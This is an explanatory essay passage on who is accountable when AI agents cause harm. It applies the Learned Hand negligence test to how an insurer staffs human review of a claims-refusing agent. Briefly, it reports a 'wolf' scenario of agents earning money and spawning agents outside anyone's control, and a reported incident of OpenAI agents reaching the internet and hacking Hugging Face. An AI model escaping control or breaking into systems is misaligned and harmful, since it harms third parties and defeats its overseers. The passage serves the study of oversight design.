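Baum and colleagues say that two parties can each owe a full explanation for the same harm, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them. That leaves open whom to ask first. The insurer could settle this by naming the head of claims as the person who must reply to policyholders, whoever made the mistake. Although a reply would not repair the kitchen floor, preparing it would force someone senior to find out what had happened.

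### Sorting agents like animals

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center would first ask what sort of agent caused the harm. As Farrar explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), their framework draws on medieval English law, which regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and had wolves killed. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is responsible for them:

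| Class | Danger | Responsible owner | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | A city's chatbot gives businesses wrong legal advice |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A hospital's system helps decide which emergency patients to treat first |
| Fox | Low | No | Thousands of developers copy and modify an open model |
| Wolf | High | No | Agents earn money and create more agents outside anyone's control |

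Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) compares AI agents to animals. Owners are responsible for their dogs whatever the breed, but a pit bull needs closer regulation than a Pomeranian. The aim is to bring the agents that resemble foxes and wolves under the same rules. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent that doesn't carry identification of its owner. A shop could let agents browse but not buy.

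This is an easy way to match oversight to risk, but it conflates whether anyone can control an agent with whether anyone is responsible for it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face. Farrar presents this as a version of the wolf scenario. OpenAI had lost control of the agents, but they were clearly still OpenAI's. If an agent counted as a wolf instead of a pit bull once its company lost control of it, the company could benefit from its own failure.

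An agent's risk class can also change when someone adds it to a chain. A document reader is fairly harmless until another agent uses its reports to refuse claims. Classing the orchestrating agent as dangerous also doesn't help the insurer divide the checking between the handler and the claims manager.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Economists have a test for how much care is enough, which they trace to Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In that case, the captain of a tug in New York Harbor had sent his deckhand and a harbourmaster from another company to check that a row of barges was secure in January 1944. They adjusted the ropes, but the barges broke loose, and one of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour.

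Hand held the employers of both men liable, since sharing the decision with the deckhand did not excuse the harbourmaster. But the barge's owner could recover only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking, because its attendant had left the evening before. Nobody was on board to notice the leak and call the tugs, which could have kept the barge afloat.

To decide whether the owner should have had someone on board, Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

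B < P × L

Hand said there could be no general rule about absent attendants, because the risk varies with place, time and weather, and attendants must be able to go ashore sometimes. He required an attendant only during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour.

Mukherjee and Chang apply the formula to AI agents. The burden would include the cost of human oversight, or of forbidding an agent to create certain agents below it. They suggest that an AI system's own predictions of risk could serve as evidence of the probability and the loss.

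In a chain, several people can take precautions against the same harm, so the test has to compare the cost of each extra precaution with the extra harm it prevents. Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, give an example with an expected loss of $100. One party can prevent all of it for $60, and the other can halve it for $40. If the second party has already spent the $40, the first would be spending $60 to prevent only the remaining $50 of expected loss, which makes no sense.

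A court that asked what the second party should have done would reach a different answer. The cheapest solution was for the first party to spend $60 and the second to spend nothing, so the court would find the first party negligent. Feldman and Kim think Hand looked at what people actually did, because he expected barge owners to allow for careless tug crews. They also show that this version of the test can give both sides a reason to be careless, or lead the wrong one to take care, which is a reason to assign checks in advance.

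### The test applied to the insurer

Suppose that 1% of the orchestrating agent's decisions are wrong and each wrong decision causes $5,000 of harm on average. The expected harm is then $50 per decision. A ten-minute review at $36 an hour costs $6. These figures are invented. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 39% of errors, the share that Dissanayake and colleagues found among programmers.

| Review | Share of remaining errors caught | Harm prevented per decision | Worth $6? |
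|---|---|---|---|
| First | 39% | $19.50 | Yes |
| Second, independent of the first | 39% | $11.90 | Yes |
| Second, relying on the first | 5% | $1.50 | No |

The second reviewer does the same job for the same pay in both rows. The review is worth almost twice its cost if the reviewer reads the file before seeing the handler's decision, but only about a quarter of its cost if the reviewer skims a decision the handler has already approved.

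By the same arithmetic, a third independent review would prevent about $7.30 of harm and just pass the test. That estimate is probably too high, because some errors are hard for any reviewer to catch. If reviewers catch 8% of one half of the errors and 75% of the other half, the second review prevents about $6.50 of harm and the third only $2.90. A review may also cost more than $6, because claims waiting for one take longer to settle. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can undermine an agent's main benefit, which is that it works on its own.

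The following analysis applies Hand's test to the insurer and does not describe current law. If repeating the same review is a poor use of money, each link should do something that the link below it cannot do or has not done.

**The handler checks cases.** The handler's review comes first, so it prevents the most harm. The handler should compare the agent's reason for refusing a claim with the documents in the file.

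**The claims manager tests the handler's checking.** A handler who reviews 40 refusals on each of 20 working days prevents about $15,600 of expected harm a month, but none without reading the files. Suppose the manager plants ten wrong refusals a month at a cost of $20 each. A handler who catches 39% of errors has less than a 1% chance of missing all ten, so missing them all would be a clear warning sign. The $200 is well spent if the test has more than about a 1.3% chance of preventing a month of unread files. The manager should also reread a small sample of files before seeing the handler's decisions, to find kinds of error that nobody has thought to plant.

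If the handler is not reading the files, a full review by someone else would prevent $19.50 of harm per decision instead of $1.50. A manager who discovers this would have to arrange such reviews until the handler's checking improved.

**The head of claims sets limits and staffing.** Suppose the target rises to 80 refusals a day and the handler, with half as much time for each, catches 10% of errors instead of 39%. A second handler would cost $240 a day and prevent another $1,160 of expected harm. The first handler can't decide to add one, and the claims manager probably can't either, but the head of claims can. The head of claims can also limit what the agent may do, which may cost less than any review.

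**The board makes sure that warnings reach it.** Directors need the number of wrong refusals in their monthly report, because without it they could not tell whether the rest of the system works. Adding it takes very little work. They also need a way to hear from staff without going through managers whose bonuses depend on the backlog. They would add almost nothing by reading the refusals themselves.

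Like existing law, this division makes senior people responsible mainly for the system. But they would count as careless whenever they left out a precaution whose benefits outweighed its burdens, a much stricter standard than the bad faith that shareholders have to prove in Delaware.

### Irreversible harm

Average harm can be misleading when a few cases are much worse than the rest. Suppose that 98% of wrong refusals cause $1,000 of harm, and the other 2% cause $200,000 because a family loses its home. The average is still about $5,000, but reviewing a refusal of the first kind prevents only $3.90 of expected harm, while reviewing one of the second kind prevents $780. If the insurer can tell them apart in advance, it should send the high-risk refusals to two or three independent reviewers. Even a second reviewer who relied on the first would prevent about $61 of expected harm in each high-risk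 case.

Taken literally, the test would also let the insurer stop reviewing the small claims, although $1,000 may be a serious loss to someone with no savings. The formula counts the money lost regardless of who loses it. A minimum level of checking for every refusal, like the one Tomašev and colleagues propose for sensitive tasks, would correct some of that unfairness.

When harm is permanent, the timing of a review matters as much as its quality. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing actions afterwards is not enough if an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Emergency stops and attempts at reversal may also come too late. The paper suggests holding back the risky action while the agent continues with work that does not depend on it. For example, the orchestrating agent could hold a refusal letter for the handler to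 review while it keeps paying valid claims.

### Agents that outperform their reviewers

If the agent improves until only 0.1% of its decisions are wrong, the expected harm falls to $5 per decision, and a review that catches 39% of errors prevents $1.95 of it, less than the $6 the review costs. With these figures, reviewing every decision stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 0.3%.

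A review could even do harm. Suppose the handler mistakenly overturns one correct decision in 500, and each mistake also costs someone $5,000. The reviews would then cause about $10 of harm per decision to prevent $1.95. In that case, the handler should overrule the agent only on evidence the agent missed or misread, such as an invoice or an assessor's report, and not because the decision feels wrong.

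The insurer would still need people to confirm that the error rate is 0.1% and to notice if it rises. Blind samples, planted errors and occasional visits by an assessor would therefore matter more as routine reviews became less useful.

Darapaneni and colleagues give a reason to keep more reviews, which is that an unreviewed error can lead to others. Their formula for the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is:

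(c − h) / 2βh

Here c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. The formula applies when h is smaller than c and the result lies between 0 and 1. If c is $6, h is $5 and β is 1.5, an illustrative value from the book, the insurer should leave only about 7% of decisions unreviewed. But the formula assumes that a review catches every error, and one homeowner's claim seldom affects another's. The formula is better suited to work such as programming, where later code depends on earlier code.

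A high accuracy score does not show how much review an agent needs either. Wang and colleagues cite a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The insurer should therefore ask company A how much human review its agent needs to reach a given error rate, then measure this on the insurer's own claims.

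### Supervisors with too many agents

Management researchers use the term "span of control" for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues ask what the equivalent number is for AI agents, but do not propose one because it depends on the task, how reliable the agents are and how serious mistakes would be.

At the insurer, the number of agents a handler can supervise depends mainly on how many decisions need a review. At ten minutes each, a handler can do 40 reviews a day. If each agent makes 200 decisions a day and 10% are refusals, the handler can properly supervise two agents. With ten agents, the handler would have two minutes for each refusal.

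*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that the problem is worst when work is easy to do but hard to verify. Using AI to monitor the agents helps with volume, but the paper notes that the monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch. Overload may also go unnoticed for a long time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" and says it can begin well before any particular failure gets through.

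Some companies avoid the problem by limiting how many steps their agents take without human intervention. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. At the other extreme, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review.

Some evidence suggests that this work strains the people who do it. Researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers. Those whose work with AI required more oversight reported 14% more mental effort and 19% more information overload, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that the workers most at risk were using multiple tools or overseeing multiple agents. These findings are self-reported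 and do not show how many agents a person can oversee before starting to miss errors.

Hand's test requires care that an overloaded handler cannot provide but the insurer can. Properly reviewing one more agent's 20 daily refusals would cost $120 and prevent $390 of expected harm. If the insurer will not pay for that review, it should run fewer agents. Whoever assigned the extra agents is mainly the careless party, but the handler should still report the problem and refuse to approve letters they haven't read.

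Otherwise the handler becomes a moral crumple zone, or what the legal scholar Melanie Fink calls a "liability sponge". As a safeguard, Artzt and deVadoss sensibly propose counting oversight as meaningful only if the person has enough information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends measuring how reliably human reviewers catch problems when AI monitoring has gaps or fails. The insurer could measure this by planting errors each time it gives a handler another agent. With an expected harm of $50 per decision, a $6 review isn't worth its cost if the handler catches fewer than 12% of errors. The head of claims should stop adding agents long before the catch rate falls that low, because each percentage point it drops costs policyholders another 50 cents per decision.
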